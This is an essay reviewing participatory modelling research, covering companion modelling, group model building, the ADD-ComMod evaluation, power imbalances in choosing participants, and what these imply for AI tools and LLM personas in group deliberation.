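# AI as an aid to group deliberation: lessons from participatory modelling

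## What participatory modelling is and how it has been evaluated

Participatory modelling is a family of methods in which stakeholders help to build, check or use a model of a shared problem before they decide what to do. Stakeholders are the people who can affect the decision or are affected by it. The model may be a diagram, a board game or a computer simulation. The two best-known forms are companion modelling, which came from French research on natural resources, and group model building, which researchers in the Netherlands and New York State developed from the 1980s. Practitioners of both have spent years studying how a shared model affects a group.

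Participatory modellers' evidence is now also useful for judging AI tools that support group deliberation. Language models are AI systems trained on text, and they can converse, summarise and write code. They can now interview the members of a group, draft a statement of what they agree on and run their discussion. Anyone who sets up or judges such a tool has to ask who takes part, who controls the tool's assumptions and how much it influences the result, which participatory modellers have also had to ask about themselves.

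A shared model is most useful when people disagree about how a situation works and have not noticed. On Tarawa, an atoll in the Pacific republic of Kiribati, fresh water collects in lenses under the larger islands. *AtollGame* (Dray, Perez and colleagues, 2006) describes two views of this water: the traditional view, in which a family's land, well and water go together, and a view introduced by science, in which everyone on an island draws on the same body of water. Neighbours who hold different views can argue for years about whether a pump is fair without realising that they disagree about where the water comes from. If both help make a diagram or a game, they have a chance of finding that out.

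In *Tools and methods in participatory modeling*, Voinov, Jenni and colleagues define participatory modelling as a learning process, aimed at action, that turns what stakeholders know, including things they have never put into words, into a shared formal representation. They call the model a "boundary object", something with enough common meaning that people with different worldviews can use it to communicate. They think the model's distance from real life can also let a group discuss matters that would otherwise be too painful or taboo.

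### A companion modelling cycle

Companion modelling, or ComMod, combines role-playing games with agent-based models, which are simulations where the overall result emerges from many individual actors following rules and interacting. Bousquet, Etienne and D'Aquino (2014), in *Introduction*, date its first outline to 1996. Barreteau (2003), in *Our Companion Modelling Approach*, a charter with eleven co-signatories, describes an endless loop of fieldwork, modelling and simulation, in which every assumption behind the model is open to refutation after each contact with the field.

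The Tarawa project, AtollGame, shows the early steps well. The government had declared water reserves over privately owned land on two islands and was pumping about 1,300 cubic metres a day, roughly 30 litres per person, to the crowded south of the atoll. Conflict, illegal settlement and vandalism followed. Officials were then surveying two more islands, and the researchers wanted to help landowners and government avoid the same problems there.

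Dray and colleagues began by interviewing 30 people chosen to speak for religious, cultural, administrative, educational and gender groups. Each interviewee commented on photographs of the atoll, then drew the main features of their home island, and then played a card game. The interviewer held 60 cards, laid down "Coconut", "Rainfall" and "Groundwater", and asked what else belonged in the water cycle and how its parts affected one another. Later rounds added households, pigs and crops, then the government and the water agency. The researchers used a further 24 interviews, with a more structured questionnaire, to check these general accounts against what individual islanders did.

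In the card game, people often left the sanitation cards out of the water cycle, although most of them had talked about pollution when looking at the photographs. This matters for designing interviews, human or automated, because the team would have formed a different idea of what islanders knew if it had used only one of the two exercises.

The researchers then built the conceptual model. They coded the transcripts into three lists (social and institutional things, places, and passive or biological things) and used the grammar of people's sentences to link the items. From this they drew a single chart of the kinds of thing in the system and the relations among them. Jones, Perez and colleagues (2008) report in *Evaluating Participatory Modeling* that the team kept only common viewpoints and shared representations, so that all sides would see the game as neutral. That choice is defensible,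 but it means that a view only one group held would be left out of the game.

The team then simplified the chart into a role-playing game, which 16 people played over two days. The players were community members, government representatives and one person from the sanitation and public health project that the work was part of. In such games, each player makes a role's decisions, sees what happens to the water or the harvest, and starts the next round from there. Organisers can also swap the roles. *Companion Modelling for Collective Learning & Action in Water Management*, by Barnaud, Promburom and colleagues, describes one session in which upstream and downstream villagers in a Bhutanese watershed played each other's roles.

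A computer simulation can run in minutes a game that would take players days. On Tarawa, the plan was for a computer version to replace the board once the rules became too complicated. Barnaud and colleagues explain that this is possible because a role in the game corresponds to an agent in the program, the board to its map, and a round to a time step.

Their account of Mae Salaep, a village in the hills of northern Thailand, covers the cycle through to the discussion of scenarios. Under the local rule, a farmer who had laid pipes in a stream could stop others from taking water further upstream. Players suggested small weirs that groups of households would share, and tried them out in the game. This raised the question of how to divide the water behind each weir, so researchers and villagers used the simulation to compare equal shares with shares proportional to the size of a household's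 plantation. The researchers returned three weeks and three months later to interview people and run more simulations with small groups.

The researchers had arrived with a question about soil erosion. The second cycle dealt with credit for planting crops that hold the soil, and the model turned to irrigating those crops only in the third, at the villagers' request.

### A group model building session

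In group model building, a facilitator helps a group, often from a single organisation, build a system dynamics model or diagram. System dynamics represents a situation with stocks (things that accumulate), flows (what fills and drains the stocks) and feedback loops (chains of cause and effect that return to where they started).

Suppose that the managers, doctors and booking staff of a hospital meet about a waiting list that will not shrink. The facilitator, who runs the discussion without being one of the people who decide, asks everybody to write down what affects the list. The modeller, who turns the answers into variables, rules and numbers, makes the list a stock, with referrals flowing in and operations flowing out:

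list next week = list this week + referrals − operations

A booking clerk says that family doctors refer more patients when they hear that the wait is short. The modeller draws an arrow from the waiting list to the waiting time, another from the waiting time to referrals, and a third from referrals back to the waiting list. The group's diagram now shows a feedback loop that works against every attempt to shorten the list.

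The next step is to add numbers. The list holds 600 people, and the hospital receives 100 referrals and performs 100 operations a week, so the wait is six weeks and the list stays the same length. The clerk guesses that each week cut from the wait would bring ten more referrals a week. The group can then test a policy, such as hiring enough staff for 120 operations a week. Without the loop, the list would shrink by 20 people a week and be empty in 30 weeks. With the loop, referrals rise until they also reach 120 a week, and the list settles at 480 people, a four-week wait.

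The last step is to check how much the result depends on each assumption. If cutting the wait by a week brings two extra referrals instead of ten, the same policy clears the list within a year. The case for hiring therefore depends on a clerk's guess, so someone should check the referral records.

In *Group Model Building*, Andersen, Vennix and colleagues count such sensitivity checks, and comparisons with administrative data, among the benefits of building a formal model with the group in the room. But a system dynamics model needs stocks, flows, loops and specific parameter values before it will run, and they warn that a team that manages this badly can stifle the discussion it is there to help. Many of their own projects end without a calibrated, running model, although that remains the stated aim.

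Andersen once thought that no client group could help formulate and code such a model. John Rohrbaugh, a social psychologist and colleague at Albany, set out to prove him wrong with pilot projects in which the team typically worked through the night. In the first successful project, the team did not separate modelling from facilitating. After reflecting on it, they divided the work into five separate roles.

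The steps can be spread over several meetings. Catalyst, a regional planning project in the Australian state of New South Wales, followed a similar order without using the name. By Jones and colleagues' count, participants drew systems diagrams in 36 workshops before moving on to scenarios and then to a simulator.

### Aids and deciders

A tool can help a group like the one in the hospital in several ways, which differ in how much they leave to its members.

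| What the tool does | In the hospital example |
|---|---|
| Elicit | Asks each person what affects the list |
| Represent | Turns the answers into stocks, flows and loops |
| Simulate | Calculates the list week by week under a policy |
| Summarise | Writes up what the group agrees on and what it still disputes |
| Recommend | Names 120 operations a week as the best option |
| Decide | Sets the staffing level |

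A deliberation aid informs, structures or summarises a group's discussion and leaves the decision to the group. Eliciting, representing, simulating and summarising are all ways of aiding deliberation. A decider is a tool whose output determines the decision, either because a formal rule makes it binding or because everyone follows it in practice.

Software that recommends options can either help a group decide or decide for it. If the hospital's board approves whatever option the software ranks first, year after year, the software is deciding, even though the minutes record a vote. Constant approval could also mean that the recommendations were good, so it helps to look at whether a board member's objection ever changed anything.

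Companion modellers clearly present their method as an aid. Barreteau writes that it aims to enrich the decision-making process, not to produce decisions or definitive results. He describes using it before technical choices are made, to help people reach a common view of the problem. But a tool with this aim can still do harm. If the modeller in the hospital had left out the clerk's loop, for example, hiring would have looked like a solution, and the group would have freely chosen it on the basis of a faulty model.

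### Why this evidence bears on AI, and where the comparison is weak

In each of these cases, a technical intermediary turns what people say into a formal object and returns it to the group, which discusses that object from then on. Dray and colleagues did this with transcripts and a chart. A language model does it when it condenses two hundred residents' comments into a page of common ground. Like the islanders, the residents can see the result more easily than what was left out.

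Voinov and colleagues count modellers among the stakeholders, with interests and biases of their own. They warn that the choice of method can give more power to people who already know the method and less to those who are new to it. They also doubt that modellers choose methods with much care. They found no reports of switching methods in 180 papers on participatory modelling, and they attribute many choices to habit, since researchers trained in system dynamics, for example, tend to use it. People who have access to a language model will probably also tend to use it out of habit.

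The comparison with AI is weaker on scale, speed and cost. AtollGame drew on 54 interviews and 16 players, whereas a language model can take in contributions from thousands of people who need never meet. The three cycles in Mae Salaep ran for three, five and eight months, which gave villagers time to talk things over at home between workshops. A chatbot can return its summary before anyone has left the room. Field projects are also expensive, so they happen only when somebody wants one enough to pay for it, but people can use a cheap AI tool in meetings where nobody has asked for help.

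Companion modellers visit people at home, return the next season, and have a local reputation to protect. A language model has no such history with the people it serves, so evidence about trust, goodwill and lasting change is a poor guide to AI tools. Evidence about how people's words are translated into a model, including whose words get in and who can challenge the result, should carry over better, because a person and a program face much the same task there.

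### The ADD-ComMod evaluation

Much of what researchers know about companion modelling in the field comes from one comparative study, ADD-ComMod, which the French national research agency funded. Aubert and Perez (2008) bring together its results in *Rapport final, Synthèse de l’évaluation de 18 études de cas COMMOD*, including findings on absent stakeholders, the modellers' control of the process, and learning and action. Its aims were to judge whether the approach helps groups decide together and to identify methods that others could repeat. The plan was to cover 34 cases, but 11 evaluators reported on 18, in both rich and poor countries. Most were local in scale, and 11 concerned water. The large majority used companion modelling, but the organisers added a few that did not, including Catalyst, for contrast.

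The evaluators followed a common procedure, the Protocol of Canberra. Jones and colleagues explain it using the organisational theorist Chris Argyris's distinction between a project team's "espoused theory", its account of what each step should achieve, and the "theory in use", which is what really happens. To learn about both, the evaluator fills in a designers' questionnaire from project documents and a long interview with the team. The questionnaire covers the setting, the aims and, for each method in order, why the team chose it, what the team expected, who took part and what resulted. Using an interview guide that mirrors the questionnaire, the evaluator also asks participants what they thought the project was about, who else should have been there, and what they liked, disliked and got out of the main steps. The evaluator then looks for places where the team's and participants' accounts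 differ.

Designers had longer interviews than individual participants. For AtollGame, the evaluator interviewed two designers for about five hours and 13 of the 16 players for an average of half an hour each. For Catalyst, the designers' interview took eight hours, while interviews with eight participants took an hour each. In both cases the project team also helped decide which steps participants would be asked about, so participants might never be asked about a step that the designers thought unimportant.

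Not all the evaluators followed the protocol, either. Three applied it in full, across seven evaluations. Four changed it and explained why, across five evaluations, and the other four changed it without explanation, across six.

To compare reports as uneven as these, the study's two coordinators went through them by hand and sorted the comments by the effect each one described. They used seven kinds:

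- production of knowledge;
- change in perceptions;
- help in interacting with other people;
- change in practice;
- autonomy, roughly the participants' capacity to carry the process on by themselves;
- legitimacy, whether of the approach, the tools, the people present, the question or the proposed solutions;
- creation of a space for exchange.

They marked each comment as favourable or unfavourable. For the main types of workshop, they also recorded whether the comment came from a participant, a designer or the evaluator. The results are counts of comments.

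These counts are best used to see where praise and complaint were concentrated, as they cannot measure how large an effect was. Ten comments may come from ten people or from one, and the reports almost never state how many people took part. Aubert and Perez concede that it was not always easy to tell whose opinion a report was giving, and that the prescribed structure made evaluators repeat themselves, which could well have inflated some totals. They give no figure for how often the two coders agreed. The study also followed no comparable group that met without a model, so a favourable comment may reflect the meeting itself rather than the model. In 2014 Perez, Aubert and colleagues still described the assessment of these effects as a field under investigation (*Assessment and monitoring of the effects of the ComMod approach*).

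Another difficulty is that participants forget. Thirteen of the 18 evaluations took place after the project had ended, nine of them more than a year after. Some participants had forgotten taking part. Others could not tell the workshops apart or say how their views had changed between them. In the AtollGame interviews, held almost three years later, some people confused the game with other campaigns about water. Few criticised the project, and Jones and colleagues connect this with the cultural setting. The evaluation also relied on an interpreter.

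Jones and colleagues compared three cases and found that designers' and participants' accounts differed most in AtollGame, less in Catalyst, which was evaluated after about 18 months, and least in a plan for the Hawkesbury estuary in New South Wales, which the evaluator followed in real time. They suggest that the gap grows with the delay before evaluation. That may be so, but they had only three cases, and in the Hawkesbury project the evaluator's own observations went into the designers' questionnaire, which would bring the two accounts closer whatever the timing. Aubert and Perez also compared the four cases that evaluators had followed in real time with the rest, and saw no notable difference on questions of legitimacy.

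The choice of interviewees is harder to correct for. Each evaluator depended on the designer in charge of the site, who supplied the documents, helped to arrange the interviews and had a say in who was interviewed. On Tarawa, an associate of the project team organised the interviews. Even if everyone acted in good faith, people who had stayed on good terms with the project may have been overrepresented. Some site leaders also disputed interim results, and some had personal ties with their evaluator. Aubert and Perez's report lists both as possible sources of bias.

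The evaluators were also only partly independent. The research agency had asked for outside experts, but the work took so much time that the organisers could not always find them. Aubert and Perez count as external the six of the 11 evaluators who had not signed the ComMod charter, though a later chapter of the same report calls all 11 external. Aubert had signed the charter herself, and Perez had helped to design AtollGame. Natalie Jones, the main evaluator of AtollGame, was a co-author of *The AtollGame Experience* by Dray, Perez and colleagues (2006). People this close to the work know what to ask but also have reasons to hope for a good answer, so their criticisms of companion modelling are easier to take at face value than their praise.

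Finally, 16 of the 34 cases are missing. The list at the end of the report marks ten as dropped and six as past the deadline, but doesn't give reasons for each case. If projects that had gradually stopped or come into conflict with their participants were harder to revisit, the remaining 18 would look better than the full set.

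## Choosing who takes part when power is unequal

The convener, who sets up the group and invites its members, starts to shape the result before anyone draws a diagram or types a prompt. If the hospital had left the booking clerk out of its meeting, its model might have lacked the feedback loop, and nobody in the room would have known it was missing.

Aubert and Perez report that in 17 of the 18 cases in the ADD-ComMod evaluation, participants thought someone with a legitimate place in the discussion was absent. Participants objected to a particular person's presence in only three cases. In eight cases, participants described a dominant actor using the project for its own ends, and in seven, some of those involved withdrew.

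The figure of 17 is less serious than it looks. Almost any small group will be missing someone who should have taken part, and it is easier to see who that was once the project is over. Each case also counts the same, whether the missing person was a minor official or the landowner.

The eight cases of capture are more worrying. Aubert and Perez describe people withholding information, refusing to take part and trying to manipulate the process. This was uncommon while groups were designing models or playing games, but became more frequent in the workshops on future scenarios, probably because people have more to lose when they discuss what will actually be done. A convener who looks for capture only at the start will probably miss it.

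### A water dispute in northern Thailand

Two of the 18 cases come from a team that set out to deal with unequal power. One is the third modelling cycle in Mae Salaep, the hill village where a farmer who had laid pipes in a stream could stop others from taking water further up. *Dealing with power games in a companion modelling process* (Barnaud, Van Paassen and colleagues, 2010) begins with who held power there. The poorest households, with little or no land, earned about $200 a year in cash, slightly less than the team thought a household needed to survive. The best-off households earned $1,160. They belonged to the first clans to settle, sat on the council of elders, and were the only farmers with irrigation water.

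The better-off families had invested in pipes about fifteen years earlier and claimed that "first come, first served" was an ancestral custom. Most poorer farmers did not openly question the rule, partly because they borrowed money from these families or worked in their fields.

Two other villagers were influential. One represented the village on the council of the sub-district administration, which paid for small waterworks. He had just made a deal with an outside investor who was going to plant tea in the village and would need a lot of water. The other led the village's Christian community and supported poor households. He had been the first to suggest using companion modelling to discuss water.

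The team interviewed about two dozen farmers, the headman and the sub-district officials, and then invited 12 villagers. It wanted people from every type of farm who could defend their interests, and gave priority to those who had taken part in earlier cycles. It also tried not to leave one shy person to represent a whole category, since several women who would have been intimidated alone talked freely among acquaintances. These criteria are sensible, but choosing people who can speak up passes over the poor farmers who find it hardest.

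The researchers built the game from the private interviews because they expected that the village elite would decide what it was about if everyone designed it together in a meeting.

On the first day, the 12 villagers played roles close to their own lives. The better-off players hurried to lay pipes and shut the others out, as they did in reality. Until then they had insisted the village had no water problem, a claim that was now hard to maintain in front of everyone.

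Even so, when the facilitator asked what the problem was, nobody mentioned the rule. The council representative dominated the discussion and proposed one large reservoir above the village. Others feared that it would serve only a few farmers, but they kept quiet. The Christian leader spoke only after the facilitator asked for other suggestions. He proposed small shared weirs that would give people more water to divide. He later explained that he chose this because he knew the powerful clans would never accept a challenge to the rule. Everyone voted for the weirs except one farmer whose land lay above the streams.

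The next day the researchers interviewed each player alone. People who had said in the meeting that they lacked water because they could not afford pipes now quickly blamed the rule. On the third day, when everyone met again, the council representative got his way on sharing the water in proportion to plantation size. Three weeks later, smaller groups of similar people agreed at once on equal shares.

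People may have spoken up because the smaller groups kept their richer neighbours out of the room. They may instead have felt safe to speak because, after the workshop, a respected old farmer from one of the powerful clans had told other villagers that he favoured equal shares, to keep the peace.

The poorer farmers were heard and gained some confidence and an ally, but the project did not bring them water. Three months after the workshop, the council representative was still inclined to propose his reservoir. Ten months later he and the Christian leader were working together, and they submitted a plan that took account of farmers without water. The president of the sub-district council, who had arrived late at the workshop and then discouraged the villagers, refused to fund it.

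The 12 players also had no authority to speak for anyone else. Several said that some villagers who had not played did not share their new, more cooperative outlook.

The main facilitator was also the lead author of this account, and the outside evaluator, Annemarie Van Paassen, became a co-author. The evidence for gains in confidence comes from the team's own interviews and observations, and there was no comparison village.

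### Neutral conveners and partisan ones

The researchers in Mae Salaep did not claim to be neutral. They designed the game to make the poor farmers' position visible, and it is fair to ask who gave them the right to do that. *Equity, Power Games, and Legitimacy* (Barnaud and Van Paassen, 2013) describes the dilemma. If conveners stay neutral, the most powerful people may use the process to strengthen their position, but conveners who back the weaker side are changing a society without its mandate.

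A convener has good reasons to stay neutral. Nobody elected the convener, who will leave while the villagers live with the consequences. An outsider may misjudge what the poor want, or provoke a quarrel that makes them lose their loans and work. Powerful people can also leave the process if they see the convener as an opponent.

Rouwette, in *System dynamics and power*, describes a project that powerful people may have ended. In 2014 an African mining company began a group model building project to cut costs, and the model drew attention to how often its trucks broke down. Some managers suspected that not all the breakdowns were accidental, since each one could bring business to a firm that rented out replacements. Other members of the management team then began to question the modellers' knowledge of mining, and after a few meetings the project was cancelled. Rouwette suspects that people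 who profited from the breakdowns wanted it stopped, though he did not check this with anyone involved.

The case for taking sides is that an open invitation lets people who already have influence decide who takes part. Barnaud and Van Paassen worked in Nan, another Thai province, where a new national park threatened two villages' access to the forest. When the team discussed whom to invite, village leaders saw no point in including poor farmers with little schooling. One leader said that nobody gathered forest products any more, but the team's survey found that more than a third of the two communities depended heavily on them. If the leaders had chosen the participants, they would have left out the people with most to lose, and the talks with the park might not have covered those people's need for access to the forest.

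Even when poor people were invited, they could not always speak freely. Two poor women said in a small group that forest products for eating mattered more than those for selling. In the full meeting immediately afterwards they said the opposite, and they later explained that the village leader had asked them to.

Barnaud and Van Paassen propose a middle course they call the "critical companion" posture. The convener openly aims to give everyone an equal chance to be heard, explains the assumptions behind the process, and lets participants accept or reject them. They admit this was hard. They told the head of the park that talks would calm the conflict, and played down their wish to strengthen the villagers' position. They never used the word "power" with the villagers. A few families refused to meet the team, preferring to threaten the park with violence and forest fires.

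The people who approve the convener's aims are mostly people the convener has invited, so their approval is a weak mandate. It may be enough for insisting that everyone seriously affected is present and can also speak in private, because this is easy to defend to all sides. Promoting a particular outcome, such as equal shares of water, needs much more authority, which should come from the community or a public body. The team in Mae Salaep mostly kept to the more modest aim, although designing a game to expose the effects of a rule comes close to arguing against the rule.

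Participants may also care less about neutrality than conveners do. They credited the neutrality of the project's facilitators with helping to hold the group together in only three of the 18 ADD-ComMod cases, but credited the friendliness of the methods in 14.

### Whether the method evens out rank

The dilemma would matter less if building a model together made people of different rank behave as equals. In *The power of group model building*, Bleijenbergh, van Arensbergen and colleagues looked for this effect at a Dutch university in 2014. Six men and five women from a science faculty spent two four-hour sessions on a model of gender equality there. The researchers transcribed the recordings and sorted what people said into answers, questions, positive social reactions and negative social reactions. They found no significant difference between participants of high and low formal rank in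 any of these categories.

Bleijenbergh and colleagues take this as confirmation that group model building has an equalising effect, but 11 people are too few to support that. Suppose five had high rank and six had low rank, and the researchers compared every senior person with every junior one. The difference would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if one side had talked more in at least 27 of the 30 pairs. Seniors could therefore have talked considerably more than juniors without the test detecting it.

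The study also had no ordinary meeting for comparison, so these colleagues might have spoken as equals anyway. It measured how people talked, which can differ from who got their way. In Mae Salaep, for example, the Christian leader said very little in the first discussion but still changed its outcome.

### Letting a language model speak for the absent

Some researchers now propose to fill empty places in the group with AI personas. A persona is a fictional person created by a language model, which writes the person's background and opinions and then comments on the discussion in that person's voice.

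In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried using a language model to play characters in an assembly of 19 students on making their campus more sustainable. Citizens' assemblies usually choose their members by lot so that they resemble the population, but these students had volunteered, and most already cared about the subject. The researchers got the idea of using a language model after students in an earlier assembly struggled to play assigned characters convincingly.

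Their program transcribes the discussion and prompts the model to create three personas of people whom the decision might affect and whose views are missing. Each persona has an age, a job, an income, political leanings and a life story. When the group picks one, the model writes what this person would agree with, object to and find missing, and can also draft a question for the experts. The instructions require at least one persona with little interest in sustainability, so the designers partly decided in advance what kind of disagreement the students would hear.

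The students liked the tool, and two groups proposed questions about small businesses that closely followed a question from a persona. They left out most of the other generated questions, some of which they found too general or repetitive. One student worried that personas could become a "poor substitute" for inviting a wider range of people. Fulay and Roy did not compare the tool with ordinary role-play, or ask any business owners or university staff whether the personas resembled them. Several personas were facilities workers at the university, and the organisers could have invited a real facilities worker.

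In *Consensus or Diversity?* (2026), Xia, Wang and colleagues based their personas on responses to a Dutch climate policy survey of more than 12,000 people. A language model sorted the written arguments by topic, and a clustering program then grouped respondents with similar backgrounds and opinions. The language model wrote a profile of each group, covering its attitudes, motives, main arguments and way of life.

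During a discussion, the system compares the chat with these profiles and picks the persona that seems most clearly missing. It predicts what that persona would dispute and searches a collection of documents for evidence. Then it shows the group a card describing the persona, followed by a counterargument. It records what it has raised so that it can introduce a different persona in the next round.

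The researchers tested the system on 16 master's students in four groups. Each group discussed one policy with the persona system and another with an AI that summarised the conversation and looked for common ground. The policies were compulsory energy improvements for homes and more wind farms in the North Sea. Each discussion lasted 15 minutes, and the AI sent a message every three minutes.

With personas, most groups' average opinion became more moderate. With the consensus-seeking AI, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. Students said the personas helped them understand other people's reasons, but reported no greater respect or empathy for different opinions.

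Xia and colleagues call these results descriptive, which is appropriate with only four groups. No group talked without an AI, so the experiment can't show whether the personas moderated opinion or the consensus-seeking AI hardened it. The groups' opinions also differed at the start, and a group that begins near an extreme has more room to move toward the middle. Most importantly, the experiment measured the effect on the students, not whether Dutch homeowners would accept what the personas said on their behalf.

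Schück (2026), in *A perspective on using large language models for human data*, explains why language models might not accurately simulate people who are missing from a group. He cites Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that GPT models misrepresented marginalised people, including Black and non-binary people, more than others. Other studies he reviews found that language models often get a group's average answer right but show too little variety within the group, and that they do worse on opinions outside the United States. Stereotypes are also hard to notice when they match what readers already believe. This is a serious problem for deliberation, because a group with no poor farmers in it will find it hard to notice when a simulated one is wrong.

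One reply is that newer models may be more accurate, since most of this evidence concerns older ones. Schück himself reports a study by Argyle and colleagues in which a model's political answers came close to those of real Americans once it had detailed backgrounds to work from. Survey data like Xia and colleagues' should also help.

A persona is only as good as the information behind it. In Nan, a persona based on what village leaders said would have told the group that nobody gathered forest products. The researchers learned that some people did because they spent four months there and interviewed the poor as well as the leaders. A survey misses people who never answer it, and clustering can merge a small group into a larger one.

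A stronger reply is that otherwise, often nobody would mention the missing group at all. This is persuasive for a classroom exercise or a minor decision that must be made the same day, but much less so when the organisers could contact the group.

As a compromise, one of Fulay and Roy's students suggested that the tool could raise missing points without inventing people to make them. This would avoid pretending that anyone is speaking for the group, but other students had found the invented people's life stories helpful because they made the problems feel real.

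A persona can supply an argument, but however accurate it is, it has no stake in the outcome, and the people it portrays cannot use it to bargain or to withhold their consent. The Christian leader in Mae Salaep, by contrast, judged what the powerful clans would tolerate, waited for the right moment and later won over a rival. The families in Nan who rejected the talks could refuse to come. Personas are therefore most useful before the invitations go out, when they can suggest whom to look for.

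### The choices open to a convener

Conveners can combine several ways of choosing participants, each of which suits some situations better than others.

| Choice | When it fits | Signs that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Invite everyone, or let local leaders choose | People have similar influence and do not depend on one another | Problems that people describe in private never come up in the meeting |
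| Draw names by lot | The decision affects a large population | Mostly enthusiasts accept, or the only member of a weak group hardly speaks |
| Pick people to cover the range of interests | The convener has studied who is affected and how | Those outside the room say that nobody there speaks for them |
| Meet the weaker groups separately first | People would have to contradict someone they depend on | They reverse their statements once their leaders are present |
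| Bring in those who control the money or the decision | The plan cannot go ahead without them | They come late, question the convener's competence or ignore the result |
| Use AI personas | Nobody from the group can come and little is at stake | The people portrayed reject the portrait, or organisers use it as a reason not to invite them |

Most of these signs are visible only to someone who talks to people privately, including people who did not take part. A convener can also ask each participant at the first session who else should be there. The ADD-ComMod evaluators asked that question, but usually after the project had ended, when it was too late to invite anyone.

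## Building the model and controlling its assumptions

A group can include the right people and still lose control of its model. *Coproducing flood risk knowledge* (Landström, Whatmore and colleagues, 2011) describes a typical project on a river basin in Portugal. In the first workshop, 57 stakeholder representatives defined the problem, and in the second, 17 helped to lay out a model with 91 variables. The researchers then wrote the equations, set the numbers and tested the model by themselves. By the time 20 representatives came to the third workshop to see it run, the researchers had made many of the choices that would shape its results.

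Somebody chooses on the group's behalf at seven points. The table shows who usually makes each choice and how a person at the meeting about the hospital waiting list could object to it.

| Choice | Who usually makes it | A possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| The question | The convener or funder | "We should ask who waits longest, not how long the list is." |
| The boundary | The modeller, often by choosing a method | "You've left out patients who give up and pay a private clinic." |
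| The variables | Participants suggest them, and the modeller merges or drops them | "I mentioned cancelled operations. Where did they go?" |
| The behavioural rules | The modeller | "Doctors refer people when patients insist, however long the wait is." |
| The numbers | The modeller, between meetings | "Ten extra referrals is a guess. What happens with two?" |
| The indicators shown | The modeller | "Show urgent cases separately from the average." |
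| The scenarios run | Participants suggest them, within what the model can represent | "Try fewer cancellations instead of more staff." |

The question matters most, because it limits everything after it. *Purpose, processes, partnerships, and products*, by Gray, Voinov and colleagues, describes a project in Zambia that the United States Agency for International Development (USAID) commissioned. USAID wanted to know whether its support for conservation agriculture, which includes reduced ploughing and planting trees on farms, helped or hindered its efforts to protect wildlife. The project found no evidence of either, and identified charcoal production as the main threat to the forest. A model of USAID's two programmes alone would have missed that threat. In Mae Salaep, the villagers got the question changed, but only in the third cycle.

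A model's boundary can remove an option without anyone arguing against it. Pickering, a market town in northern England, floods repeatedly. Landström and colleagues explain that the standard British method for estimating river flow treats all the land upstream of a town as a single unit. This works well for many purposes, but makes it hard to estimate the effect of a small dam in one valley. Residents can't tell from the results that the method has made some solutions hard to test.

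Even the choice of a map can influence what people propose. Barnaud, Le Page and colleagues (2013), in *Spatial representations are not neutral*, return to the dispute between villagers and the national park in Nan and argue that a realistic map encourages people to divide land with boundaries, when both sides might gain more from rules for sharing the forest. They compare this to two sisters who halve an apple when one wants the flesh for cooking and the other wants the seeds for planting. Their argument rests on one conflict and a reading of earlier work, some of which favours realistic maps because the detail helps people express more varied views. A modeller who isn't sure could try both a map and a more abstract board with the same group.

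Participants usually have more influence over the variables. In a Tanzanian project that Gray and colleagues describe, 127 people living near the Serengeti National Park took part in nine workshops on the hunting of zebra and wildebeest for meat. The researchers fixed only hunting, the number of zebra and the number of wildebeest as variables in advance. The participants supplied the rest and rated the strength of each link. Their diagrams had an average of 36 variables and 90 links.

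Participants find it harder to follow what happens when someone merges several diagrams. In Zambia, the research team did this between workshops. A participant whose point disappears at that stage can't easily tell whether the team judged it unimportant, folded it into another variable or forgot it.

Behavioural rules are even harder to challenge, because they are usually in the program's code. *Role-playing games for opening the black box of multi-agent systems* (Barreteau, Bousquet and Attonaty, 2001) describes SHADOC, an agent-based model of irrigation in the Senegal River valley. After a bad season, a simulated farmer copies all the rules of another farmer who seems to have done well. A real farmer could reasonably object that he can't copy a neighbour who has more money, but only if he knows about the rule.

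In the same model, each plot receives twice as much water as the next one downstream, a figure that any farmer could question. Modellers can ask participants for such figures. Gray and colleagues report that in Cameroon, biologists wrote the part of a model that simulated blue duikers, a small antelope, but villagers helped to set the chance that a snare would catch one. D'Aquino, Le Page and colleagues (2003), in *Using Self-Designed Role-Playing Games and a Multi-Agent System*, went further in Senegal. At one workshop, participants scored each type of soil for each use. A clay soil got 10 for rice and 1 for gardening, while a sandy soil got 0 for rice and 9 for gardening.

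D'Aquino and colleagues also used a "sanction" figurine to mark needs that went unmet during a year of the game. This was a good indicator because players could see on the board who had gone short, which they could have missed if they had looked only at the total harvest. People seldom think of an indicator as an assumption, because changing it doesn't change the calculation, but the choice of indicator affects which policy looks successful.

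Participants have the most freedom when they choose scenarios. The Cameroonian villagers discussed keeping out hunters from elsewhere, limiting the snares each hunter could set and creating a reserve. But by then, the earlier choices have determined which ideas the model can test.

### How much control modellers kept

Aubert and Perez recorded how often modellers limited participants' control in the 18 ADD-ComMod cases. The modellers imposed the methods and tools in 17 cases, controlled how information was combined in ten, and controlled how it was collected in eight. In nine cases, participants lacked opportunities to learn the methods.

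The figure of 17 sounds the worst but is probably the least important. Farmers arguing about a stream don't ask for an agent-based model, so somebody has to suggest one, and they may be happy with it. Control over combining the information is more serious, because the modeller then decides which of two conflicting accounts goes into the model, and participants who don't see this happen can't object.

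Aubert and Perez also report that a workshop for validating the model was among the main events in only five cases, which suggests that checking it was a low priority.

The modellers tried to reduce their influence. In 12 cases they were transparent about how they made and approved choices, in 10 they used methods adapted to all the participants, and in 8 they let participants decide which issues to discuss. They clearly separated their own roles in only one case.

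Aubert and Perez believe that transparency helped, but they did not measure its effect. Modellers often stayed in charge even when they were transparent. Methods were imposed in 17 of the 18 cases and there was transparency in 12, so at least 11 cases had both. Explaining a choice is much less useful to people who can't change it than to people who still can. In 16 cases, participants also did not feel able to continue the process on their own.

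### Why participants could not always refute the model

Aubert and Perez found that participants had difficulty challenging the models in practice, even though the charter promised that every assumption would be open to refutation and the modellers had taken precautions. They give two reasons. The model was a black box, so people saw its results but not how it produced them, and people were used to deferring to expert models. Aubert and Perez do not count the cases, but they recommended that the charter warn about this difficulty.

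These reasons need different remedies. A farmer who doesn't understand how a program shares out water needs an explanation, but one who understands it and thinks it is wrong may still assume that the scientists know better. More explanation could strengthen that assumption by showing how much the scientists know. Seeing a modeller change something because a participant objected would probably help more.

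Aubert and Perez say that people's ability to refute a model depends mainly on whether they can grasp its complexity and are willing to help build it. This puts too much of the responsibility on the participants. The modeller chooses how complex the model is, as Aubert and Perez's own wording acknowledges, and can make it simpler. They are clearer about power, writing that a modeller can strengthen participants' strategies or overturn them by selecting what goes into the model.

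When participants can't test part of a model, their approval is weak evidence that the part is right. In Cameroon, 36 of the 42 people interviewed thought the model represented reality fairly. Hunters could judge the snares from experience, but they had less basis for judging the biologists' rules for how antelopes breed and claim territory.

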